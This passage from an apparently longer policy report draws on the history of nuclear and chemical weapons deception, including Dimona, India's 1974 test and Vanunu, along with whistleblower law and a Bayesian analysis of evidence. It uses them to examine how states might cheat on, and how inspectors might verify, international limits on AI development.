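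Staff at Dimona spent weeks preparing for each visit, according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025). By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was at least considering that Israel might be hiding a plant. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief, Thomas Hughes, passed on a report from Tel Aviv that Israel had finished, or nearly finished, a separation plant at Dimona. He wanted the next team to investigate. The team went in late April and stated flatly that no such plant existed or was under construction. It is not known whether its members had seen Hughes's memorandum. About a month later, on the eve of the Six-Day War, Israel assembled its first nuclear devices.

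American intelligence therefore had correct information about the plant in 1960 and again in 1967, while the visits gave false reassurance for years. The visitors were competent, but they depended on their hosts for almost everything they learned. They also recommended further visits at least once a year, and the State Department continued to worry that Israel had hidden a decision to build weapons.

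### How much rests on documents

Much of what the Americans missed came out decades later, from people whose accounts are harder to check than the written records.

| What happened | How we know |
|---|---|
| Israel told visitors that Dimona was a step towards civilian nuclear power | The visitors' own reports |
| Eshkol refused a second day, access to records and independent measurements | American diplomatic records |
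| Eshkol feared that visitors would find the reprocessing plant | An Israeli document from September 1963, published in 2020 |
| France supplied a complete weapons complex, including the underground plant | Testimony in 1986 from Francis Perrin, who had been France's high commissioner for atomic energy |
| Israel assembled nuclear devices in 1967 | A participant's account, published in 2017 after his death |
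| Hosts showed visitors a false control room | Unnamed Israelis quoted by the journalist Seymour Hersh in 1991 |

The documents are enough to show that Israel lied to the visitors. The visitors wrote down what their hosts told them, and Eshkol's fear shows that he knew about the plant they were not supposed to find. Hersh's account of a false control room is plausible but much less certain. Bunk, a history website, adds that Israel built fake walls around the lifts to the plant, but this detail also comes from later accounts.

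### The promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons

On 2 April 1963 Shimon Peres, the deputy defence minister in charge of Israel's nuclear programme, unexpectedly met Kennedy at the White House. When Kennedy asked about the programme, Peres said that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region and certainly would not be the first to do so. This answer became Israel's official formula. Peres later said he had improvised it because he wanted neither to reveal state secrets nor to tell an outright lie.

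In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official negotiating the sale of Phantom fighter jets to Israel, tried to find out what Israel meant by "introduce". The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that in his personal view it meant testing a weapon or publicly acknowledging it. Warnke thought possessing all the parts was enough. President Lyndon Johnson told Warnke to back off, according to *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is* (Burr and Cohen, 2014). Israel and the United States completed the sale, and each kept its own interpretation.

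This deception differed from the one at Dimona because, after Rabin's answer, American officials knew how Israel might interpret its promise and sold it the jets anyway. From then on, the ambiguous wording did more to hide that possible interpretation from other people, including members of Congress.

President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, and most of his senior advisers favoured pressing Israel to stop. That July, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Nixon refused to withhold the jets. The last American team visited Dimona the same month, under restrictions so tight that it could not make a full examination. Its members concluded that their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection, according to George Washington University's *Americans Visit Dimona*.

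On 26 September Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. No record of what they agreed has surfaced. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised not to test or declare a weapon and to keep the programme out of sight, and that the White House then stopped pressing her. In February 1970 Rabin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Israel would not sign the NPT. The White House ended the visits without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange the next visit in June.

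In a 1969 memorandum quoted by JTA, a Jewish news agency, Kissinger wrote that the Israelis had "persistently deceived us" about their nuclear programme. But he thought public knowledge of Israeli weapons would be almost as dangerous as the weapons themselves.

An AI agreement could leave a similar gap. A government that promised only not to "deploy" a dangerous model could train one, keep it in a state laboratory and say it had kept its word.

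### India's peaceful explosion

When Kennedy pressed Eshkol for inspections in 1963, Eshkol asked whether the United States also expected to inspect India. The American ambassador did not answer directly.

In 1956 Canada agreed to help India build a research reactor, largely as development aid, and the United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water for it. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, which India could make into fuel itself. The reactor, known as CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither supplier secured effective inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist when they made these deals.

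India opened a plant to separate plutonium from CIRUS fuel in 1964. China tested its first nuclear bomb that October, two years after defeating India in a border war, and some Indian politicians began calling for India to build its own.

India's promises left unclear whether a nuclear explosion could count as peaceful. The idea seemed less strange then, when American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The NPT, which India refused to sign, offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But it banned states without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, because a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon.

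Canada and the United States told India that they did not accept its interpretation. In 1970 American officials said that any explosion using plutonium made with American heavy water would break India's promise. In October 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that an explosion using material from Canadian-supplied reactors would make Canada reconsider all its nuclear cooperation with India. Gandhi replied that there was no need to interpret the agreements for a hypothetical case.

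By most accounts, no more than about 75 scientists and engineers worked on the device, and Gandhi consulted only a few advisers. The team exploded it beneath the desert at Pokhran on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had no intention of making weapons. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, one of the project's lead scientists, said the device had been a bomb.

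India therefore misled its suppliers about the purpose of the test, but it did not stage anything like the visits to Dimona. Canada knew for years that India might use the reactor's plutonium for a nuclear explosion, and had no good way to check. More honest officials in Delhi would have helped, and so would an agreement that banned all nuclear explosions and let inspectors account for the plutonium.

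### South Korea's laser experiment

South Korea had joined the NPT and accepted inspections, but scientists there carried out secret nuclear experiments. In early 2000, more than twelve years after the return of free presidential elections, researchers at a state institute in Daejeon used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium. Enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and reached 77 per cent. South Korea was required to report the experiment to the IAEA but did not.

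The material contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the amount needed for a bomb. But an experiment can teach scientists a method they could later use on a larger scale.

Before South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force in February 2004, inspectors asked to see the institute's laser work, and the government declined. That August, while completing its first declaration under the protocol's broader reporting rules, the government told the IAEA about the experiment and said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. It also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982, when the country was under military rule.

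Scientists had therefore done undeclared work under both a dictatorship and a democracy, and this work was revealed after the inspection rules changed. This is good evidence that stronger verification can do some of what people expect democracy to do. However, confessing was relatively easy for the South Korean government because it could blame the scientists and had no weapons programme to protect.

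### Why elections, press and parliament did not prevent it

Voters cannot punish a deception they do not know about. In India, the atomic energy department answered directly to the prime minister, and a 1962 law let the government keep much of its work secret. In Israel, military censors could stop newspapers from publishing nuclear secrets. Most of the public did not learn what was inside Dimona until 1986, when a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, spoke to a British newspaper.

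Journalists also helped spread the false findings from Dimona. JTA's *Israel Confirms Inspection by U.S. Experts of Dimona Atomic Reactor* describes American newspaper reports that the visitors had found the reactor was purely for peaceful use.

Elections can make a government less willing to accept inspections. In 1964 Eshkol asked Johnson to postpone the next visit until after the Israeli election of November 1965. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recorded that Eshkol was worried about being accused of opening the reactor to other powers (*Lyndon Johnson Administration*, 1964). American officials suspected that this was a pretext. They wrote in the State Department's *Israel's Request to Defer Inspection of the Dimona Reactor* (1964) that they had little evidence he was in such a difficult position. Whether or not Eshkol was sincere, only a leader who faced voters could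 have given this reason.

Most Indian voters who found out approved. Gandhi was facing a national railway strike and high inflation in May 1974, and the nuclear test was popular. Few Indians cared more about Canada's interpretation of the agreement than about China's bomb. If more had, public opinion might have restrained her.

Democratic institutions in the United States failed too. By 1975, American and Israeli officials were both keeping Israel's bomb secret from their legislators. That year the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain the bomb existed, although American intelligence agencies were convinced of it.

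An inspector could have learned little about any of this from a country's overall democracy score. The inspector would have needed to know how much journalists and legislators could find out about one nuclear site, which was much less than they could find out about the rest of the government. The same could be true of a military AI laboratory in a country with a free press.

### Whether partners were lenient because they were democracies

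Israel was both a democracy and a close American partner, so either could explain why the United States reacted mildly to its bomb. Pakistan in the 1980s was also an American partner, but under a military dictator, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Despite strong evidence that Pakistan was building a bomb, the Reagan administration kept sending it aid because it needed Pakistan's help to arm rebels fighting the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. The United States cut off most of the aid in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. A government evidently didn't have to be a democracy to get lenient treatment, as long as the United States needed its help.

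The United States did sometimes put pressure on friendly governments. Kennedy threatened democratic Israel over Dimona, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea, then an allied dictatorship, hard to give up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. It succeeded with South Korea partly because it was willing to put the alliance itself in question, whereas Nixon would not even delay the delivery of jets to Israel.

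The reactions to India's test are harder to explain by either regime type or alliance. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, even though India was a democracy and a fellow Commonwealth member. The United States responded more mildly and kept supplying fuel for an Indian nuclear power station, although India had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971. Kissinger saw little use in punishing India for something it could not undo, and the American heavy water in CIRUS embarrassed Washington too.

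Regime type seems to have mattered more by 2008, when the United States reopened civilian nuclear trade with India. American officials often cited India's democracy, though they also wanted the country as a counterweight to China.

In November 2004 the IAEA's governing board expressed serious concern about South Korea's experiments but did not report the country to the UN Security Council. The small quantities of nuclear material and South Korea's cooperation were good reasons for restraint. But South Korea was also an American ally, so this case cannot show how the board would have treated an unfriendly autocracy that had done the same.

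### Whether democracies cheat less often

Israel, India and South Korea disprove the claim that democracies do not cheat, but we cannot infer from them how often democracies cheat, because they were included only after being caught. To compare rates, a researcher would need to know how many governments of each regime type had something worth hiding and a chance to hide it, and how many hid it without getting caught.

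The IAEA board's formal findings of non-compliance somewhat support the view that democracies cheat less often. The board has made such findings against six states, Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, none of which was a democracy when it committed the violations. But governments vote on these findings, and the board made none against South Korea. Israel and India never accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, so hiding a weapons programme did not break the kind of agreement that the six states had signed.

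Many democracies also had less reason to cheat. West Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons, but both had American protection. Israel asked for a security guarantee in 1963 and did not get one, while India faced a nuclear-armed China without a formal ally. If democracies do cheat less often, their alliances may explain some of the difference.

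## Employees and citizens as a source of detection

American scientists visited Dimona from 1961 to 1969 without finding its underground reprocessing plant. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at the plant, photographed it from inside in 1985. Arms control specialists use the term "societal verification" for detection by employees, journalists and other citizens rather than official inspectors. Satellites can photograph a site whoever governs the country, but an employee's willingness to talk depends on what her government would do to her. If cheating is easier to hide under some regimes than others, the difference should be largest in societal verification.

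### A legal duty to report

The physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1946 that civil society should help monitor nuclear agreements, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton University workshop. Lewis Bohn, in a RAND Corporation memorandum, and Seymour Melman, in a book on inspection, developed the idea in the late 1950s. Rotblat's *Societal Verification* (1993) describes what they and others wanted.

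The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted a new UN Charter that would have required anyone who knew of a disarmament violation to report it at once to a UN inspection service. Informants and their families would have had a right to asylum, and no government could have punished them. Szilard suggested giving informants a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the report proved false. Bohn wanted each state to make it a crime to hide a violation from the inspectors, and he wanted a government's failure to publicise that law to count as a major violation.

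Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, revived these ideas when the Cold War ended. He wrote that checks 90 to 95 per cent effective were generally acceptable for non-nuclear weapons, but that a complete nuclear ban needed checks much closer to 100 per cent effective, because a state that kept even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He doubted that technology alone would achieve this, so he wanted the treaty to require national laws making it every citizen's right and duty to report violations. Telling an international body about a secret weapons programme would then be lawful instead of treason.

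Rotblat also wanted scientists to watch one another's careers. They could keep a register of specialists and notice who had changed jobs or stopped publishing. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar change in 1942, when he guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from the journals. Watching for such changes would work less well for AI, because leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons.

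His evidence that people would report came from a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. At least half of those questioned in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Across the whole survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said so, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But telling a pollster that one would inform on one's government carries none of the risks of doing it, and all six countries were democracies.

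Rotblat accepted that most people expected citizen reporting to fail in a dictatorship. He replied that if a ruler like Saddam Hussein refused to join the treaty, other states would assume he wanted a bomb and impose sanctions. If he joined, he would have to allow monitoring offices where citizens could report, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The weakness in this argument is that a law may not change what people fear. Some Iraqi officials kept hiding documents even after Saddam had ordered them to cooperate.

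Governments have not adopted the idea. During the negotiations on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, somebody proposed a "Rotblat clause" protecting citizens who report violations, but the negotiators did not agree to it. The states that joined that treaty have no nuclear weapons, so they had much less to fear from such a clause than a nuclear power would.

### How many people have to keep quiet

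An employee can expose a violation only if she knows about it, can safely reach the inspectors and expects protection afterwards. The inspectors then have to believe her.

The number of people who know about a violation depends on the kind of violation. Baker and colleagues point out that a hidden data centre involves builders, guards, suppliers and finance staff as well as researchers. A false declaration about work in a known data centre might involve only the researchers, their managers and whoever deceived the monitoring equipment.

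Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of N insiders reports with probability p in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in t years is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺᵗ.

The table uses t = 3. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for GPT-4 and Gemini. Those lists leave out many people who would notice a violation, such as data-centre staff.

| Number of insiders | p = 0.1% a year | p = 0.01% a year |
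|---|---|---|
| 75 (roughly the team behind India's 1974 nuclear test) | 20% | 2% |
| 287 (contributors named for GPT-4) | 58% | 8% |
| 500 | 78% | 14% |
| 1,254 (contributors named for Gemini) | 98% | 31% |
| 10,000 | Over 99% | 95% |

The higher p might describe a country where employees who talk risk their jobs, and the lower p one where they risk prison. The chance of a leak would then differ most between the two countries, by about 70 percentage points, for a project with roughly 850 insiders. Very small projects usually stay secret in both countries, and very large ones usually leak in both. Today's leading AI projects are close to the size where regime type would matter most.

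That could change if AI systems take over more of the research. With 20 human insiders, the chance of a report in three years is 6 per cent in the first country and under 1 per cent in the second. The democracy loses most of its advantage as a place to inspect because so few people could report a violation. A very low cap on unmonitored chips has a similar effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites. A handful of people could run a cluster slightly above that limit.

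Nobody knows the real value of p, the chance that a given insider reports the project in a given year. Vanunu said that about 150 people had access to the underground plant at Dimona. If that was true for 20 years, one person went to the press in 3,000 person-years, which gives a p of about 0.03 per cent. But a single event is compatible with anything from less than 0.001 per cent to almost 0.2 per cent. With 500 people over three years, the chance of at least one report would then be somewhere between 1 and 94 per cent.

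The formula probably overstates the chance that someone will report a large project, because insiders do not act independently. The same employer screens them for loyalty, and the same security service watches them. Suppose there is an even chance that security is so tight that nobody dares to report, and otherwise p is 0.2 per cent. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 500 people reports within three years falls from 78 to 48 per cent. Managers can also reduce N by dividing the work so that few people understand what they are helping to build.

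Insiders can also encourage one another. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Somebody still has to speak first, but such encouragement makes it easier for inspectors to corroborate a report.

### Five people and groups who talked

Vanunu lost his job at Dimona in 1985 and took his photographs to the London *Sunday Times*, which had nuclear experts question him before it published his story in October 1986. By then an Israeli agent had lured him to Rome, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. A court sentenced him to 18 years after a closed trial, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary. Israeli voters did not punish the government for any of this, and many considered him a traitor.

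The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed that the state had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while it was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. He had worked for decades in the institute that developed them, but did not write about it publicly until the autumn of 1991, when Soviet rule was collapsing. After he and a colleague published a fuller account in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992, security officers arrested him. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1994. Political opening evidently helped him to speak, although Russia's new elected government still tried to punish him. His warning also had little effect for a long time. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals until 2019, after an attempted murder in England with one of them.

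Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in August 1995. He told UN inspectors about the weapons programmes he had run and said that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. American officials later cited his defection as proof that inspectors could miss a great deal, but left out what he had said about the destruction. Inspectors had already made Iraq admit in July that it had produced biological agents, so his defection mainly sped up disclosure that was under way. Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

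In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington and named a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors visited it the following February and found a plant for enriching uranium. The exiles credited their network inside Iran, but some journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave them the information. American agencies had reportedly already been watching the site. The group wanted to overthrow Iran's government, and several of its later claims about secret sites did not hold up.

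An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" invented his account of mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. He had arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. German intelligence passed on his reports but kept the Americans away from him, and the CIA did not question him until 2004. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his account at the UN in February 2003. Days later, inspectors went to a site he had described and found a wall where he had said trucks drove in. He admitted in 2011 that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

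These cases include a democracy that punished disclosure and dictatorships that failed to prevent it. Israel punished Vanunu more harshly than post-Soviet Russia punished Mirzayanov, and information about Iraq and Iran got out through people who had left or who worked with groups abroad. Such information is often old, and the people who bring it may want a war or a revolution. It is also often hard to check. A journalist in an open country can interview a second employee, but Kamel's questioners could not telephone his former colleagues in Baghdad.

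Foreign citizens can partly make up for the lack of reports from people inside a closed state. Independent analysts now study commercial satellite images and public records, and *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* notes that most of them work in the United States and Western Europe. They tend to study countries that already worry Western governments, so a hidden Chinese data centre might attract more of their attention than a hidden American one. That would partly offset a democracy's greater difficulty in keeping secrets from its own people.

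### Whom the law protects, and for telling whom

Employees of American AI companies have recently had good reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the story. Most American whistleblower laws would not have helped him, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers he feared did not involve breaking the law. A verified limit on AI would make at least some of the conduct behind those dangers illegal.

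California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of leading AI developers who warn the authorities about certain dangers. Sayidali and colleagues criticise its high threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers reports that a developer has violated it. But its special protections apply only to staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An electrician who noticed an undeclared hall full of chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

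US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A separate House package would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. None of its bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

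The European Union protects a wider group. Under its 2019 whistleblower directive, anyone who learns of certain breaches of EU law through work can report them to national authorities or EU bodies. Since August 2026 this has included breaches of the AI Act. A whistleblower can also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a similar right to Grassley's bill.

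None of these laws was written with treaty inspectors in mind, and the table shows that they would do little to help someone who wanted to speak to an inspector.

| Law | Protected people | Protected outside recipients | Foreign or international inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff who manage serious safety risks | State attorney general and federal authorities | Not included |
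| EU directive and AI Act | Anyone who learns of a breach through work | National authorities and EU bodies; sometimes the public | EU bodies only |
| US federal bill, still pending | Employees and contractors, current and former | Regulators, law enforcement, Attorney General and Congress | Not included |
| Chinese secrecy law | Nobody who reports abroad | None abroad | A crime if the information is secret |

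Whistleblower protection is weakest for secret military projects, the ones a rival would most want to know about. In the United States, Senator Grassley's bill, as published by Congress, protects only a "lawful act". Giving a foreign government classified defence information is a serious crime there and can in some cases carry the death penalty. An engineer on a secret Pentagon AI project who told Chinese inspectors about a forbidden training run could therefore go to prison even if the bill passed. In Europe, the AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, and the whistleblower directive does not protect the disclosure of classified information.

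China is much more restrictive. Its definition of a state secret is broad enough to cover scientific and economic information, and the penalty for passing secrets abroad can be life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death. In April 2016 state television reported that a court had sentenced a former technician at a cryptography institute to death for selling documents to a foreign intelligence service. He was a paid spy, but Chinese law offers no separate route for a whistleblower who wants to tell foreigners that China is breaking an agreement. The government also pays citizens 100,000 yuan or more for especially valuable tips about threats to national security.

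Travel limits in China make it harder for employees to go abroad and disclose what they know. People whose jobs involve state secrets need permission to leave the country, and restrictions continue for a period after they change jobs. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, *The Information* reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. The authorities were apparently worried, in part, that American officials might detain the travellers, so Beijing may have been protecting them as well as its secrets.

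Chinese insiders do sometimes speak out. In 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told foreign journalists that Beijing's hospitals had many more SARS cases than officials admitted. Within weeks the government corrected the figures and dismissed the health minister. The authorities detained Jiang the following year, after he criticised the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

Cheating in commercial AI is probably easier to hide under some regimes than others. A Chinese employee who tells foreigners what his company is doing may go to prison, while an American who reports hers may lose her career. The difference is smaller for classified military projects, where both could go to prison, but the American would have a better chance of reaching a journalist or a member of Congress before anyone stopped her.

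### Rewards, asylum and private interviews

An agreement could try to make employees in closed states more willing to talk. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money their reports help it collect. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But money is of little use to someone who expects to be arrested, and the Curveball case shows that rewards can attract liars. Baker and colleagues would pay only if independent evidence confirmed a report.

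Rotblat wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous reports so that hoaxes would not overwhelm them, while Scher wants anonymous channels. Scher's approach seems better for closed states, because the people with the most to lose will not give their names. Inspectors can judge an anonymous tip by whether it contains details they can check, such as the address of a building or the serial numbers of missing chips.

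Asylum would help only those who could get out with their families. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their relatives abroad for interviews, with no Iraqi officials present. Inspectors had still not used this right when the war began four months later. Many of the scientists they asked for private interviews inside Iraq refused or wanted a witness or a tape recorder in the room, without which they could not have proved afterwards that they had revealed no secrets.

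Baker and colleagues propose a way around this problem. The inspected state would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building secured by the inspectors, and every visit would last the same length of time so that nobody watching the door could tell who had reported something. Inside, employees could read the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work and say whether they were true. Inspectors could use publications and social media to check that the state had sent the right people. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what the inspectors could ask.

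If such visits raised p in the closed country from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, the chance of a report from 500 insiders over three years would rise from 14 to 53 per cent. The visits might do less in an open country, where employees already have other ways to talk, so they are one of the few methods that could directly reduce a closed state's advantage in hiding things. However, Baker and colleagues doubt that they would work against a government that used only a small, loyal and closely watched team.

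The closed state would also have the strongest reasons to refuse private interviews. Foreigners could use them to recruit spies, and even if the questions were limited, a frightened or angry employee could volunteer information about corruption or disloyal officers as easily as about chips. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but an official in the room would frighten the witness the interview was meant to protect.

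Bohn's rule on publicity would be easier to accept and to check. A government would have to tell its citizens, on television and in newspapers, that they had a duty to report violations to the inspectors. Foreign embassies could see whether it did. The announcement would not prove that informants were safe, but a government that refused to make it would clearly be warning its employees to keep quiet.

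## How the same evidence is read differently

An employee's tip or a sensor reading still has to convince other governments that a violation took place. The substitution claim depends on those governments reading such evidence the same way, whichever country is suspected.

### How far an anomaly should move an observer

Honest observers can disagree about such a reading without either of them making a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, explains why:

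odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the state is cheating ÷ chance of the evidence if it is complying).

The odds here are the chance of a violation divided by the chance of compliance. A suspicion of 50 per cent means odds of 1 to 1, and a suspicion of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19.

In an invented case, a data centre draws more power than its declared work can explain. Such an anomaly appears in 60 per cent of violations, but also in 5 per cent of compliant cases, perhaps because a sensor is faulty or somebody logged a job late. It is therefore 12 times as likely if the state is cheating. An observer who initially saw a 5 per cent chance of cheating should raise that estimate to about 39 per cent, and one who started at 50 per cent should raise it to about 92 per cent. A second, independent anomaly should raise the estimates to about 88 and 99 per cent.

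The first anomaly widens the gap between the two observers from 45 to 53 percentage points. One still thinks the state is probably innocent, while the other is nearly certain of its guilt. The second anomaly narrows the gap to 11 points. Strong evidence can overcome a difference in starting suspicion, but only if there is enough of it and each new item is independent, which a second alarm from the same faulty sensor would not be.

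A clean inspection reassures an observer only if she thinks it could have detected cheating. The table shows how suspicion changes for an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the state is cheating, assuming a compliant state always passes.

| Chance she gives inspectors of catching a cheat on each visit | Suspicion after 1 clean visit | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
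| 80% | 17% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 49% | 46% | 37% |

The observer in the last row has a fair reason to be harder to reassure about an autocracy, since employees are less likely to talk in a closed state. If she is right that the state can hide almost anything, a cheating government would pass inspection nearly as often as an honest one, and ten visits to the wrong building would be even weaker evidence than the table suggests.

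How likely a violation must be before a government should act also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If missing a violation would do ten times as much harm as making a false accusation, it makes sense to act when the probability of a violation is above about 9 per cent. A government that fears what an autocracy would do with a forbidden model will set this threshold lower for the autocracy than for an ally, even if it thinks both are equally likely to cheat.

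### Using a record fairly

It is reasonable to be more suspicious of a government that has cheated before, but its regime type is much weaker evidence than its record. Schmid, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, writes that nobody has systematically investigated whether autocracies are less likely than democracies to comply with international rules. An observer who initially puts the probability of cheating at 50 per cent for every autocracy and 5 per cent for every democracy is assuming a large difference on very little data.

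Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already favours. One symptom is counting the record twice, first as a reason to start with a suspicion of 50 per cent and then as a reason to find the anomaly more damning than the same anomaly elsewhere. Another is treating every result as a sign of guilt. In the invented case, a check that finds no anomaly should lower the second observer's suspicion from 50 to about 30 per cent. Before the 2003 war, American analysts did not lower their suspicion of Iraq when checks found nothing.

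Writing a few months after the invasion of Iraq, Friend (2003), a former Pentagon official, asks in *After Non-Detection, What?* whether a state that behaves ambiguously should have to prove its innocence. He thought judgements about a government's intentions were too subjective a basis for rules, but that rules could take account of its unwillingness to dispel reasonable doubt. The distinction is sensible, though it is unfair to a ruler who keeps inspectors out to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

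### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poison made from moulds in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, had described aircraft dropping a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. An American laboratory had found mould toxins called trichothecenes on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and helped break an older ban on using such weapons in war.

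The biologist Matthew Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley suggested that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The spots were full of digested pollen, and Asian honeybees sometimes fly out in swarms and defecate together. The two men were caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984. British and US Army laboratories found no trichothecenes in dozens more samples, and American officials who re-interviewed refugees found that many accounts were second-hand or inconsistent.

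The US government has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place. Most scientists who have studied the samples favour the explanation that they came from bees. UN investigators could not settle the matter at the time because they could not get into Laos or Cambodia.

Meselson was probably right to doubt Washington's charge about yellow rain, but officials who believed it were right that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson found this explanation plausible for years. In 1992 he led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been and showed that the spores had drifted from a military laboratory.

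### Soviet test yields

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves recorded by distant instruments. Several tests appeared to exceed the limit, and from 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty.

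The formula for estimating the size of a nuclear explosion from its seismic waves came largely from tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, sits on older, colder rock that transmits waves better, so an explosion there looks bigger from far away than the same explosion in Nevada.

Even a small error in magnitude matters because the scale is logarithmic. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. If a test registers 0.3 units too high, analysts will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 355 kilotons.

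Seismologists had been pointing out this bias for years. The CIA lowered its estimates in 1986, but the administration kept reporting a likely violation. In 1988 an office that advised Congress on technology concluded that the whole pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. That summer each country let the other bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion at close range. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, cite the joint experiments as an example of how governments can change their minds about how much information they need. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement.

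The same mistake could easily happen with AI. Engineers might develop a power monitor on Nvidia chips in an American laboratory, then install it in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei chips. Harmless differences in hardware could set off more alarms in China, and observers who expected China to cheat would have little reason to suspect the monitor.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The United States called it a violation and feared it might be part of a nationwide missile defence.

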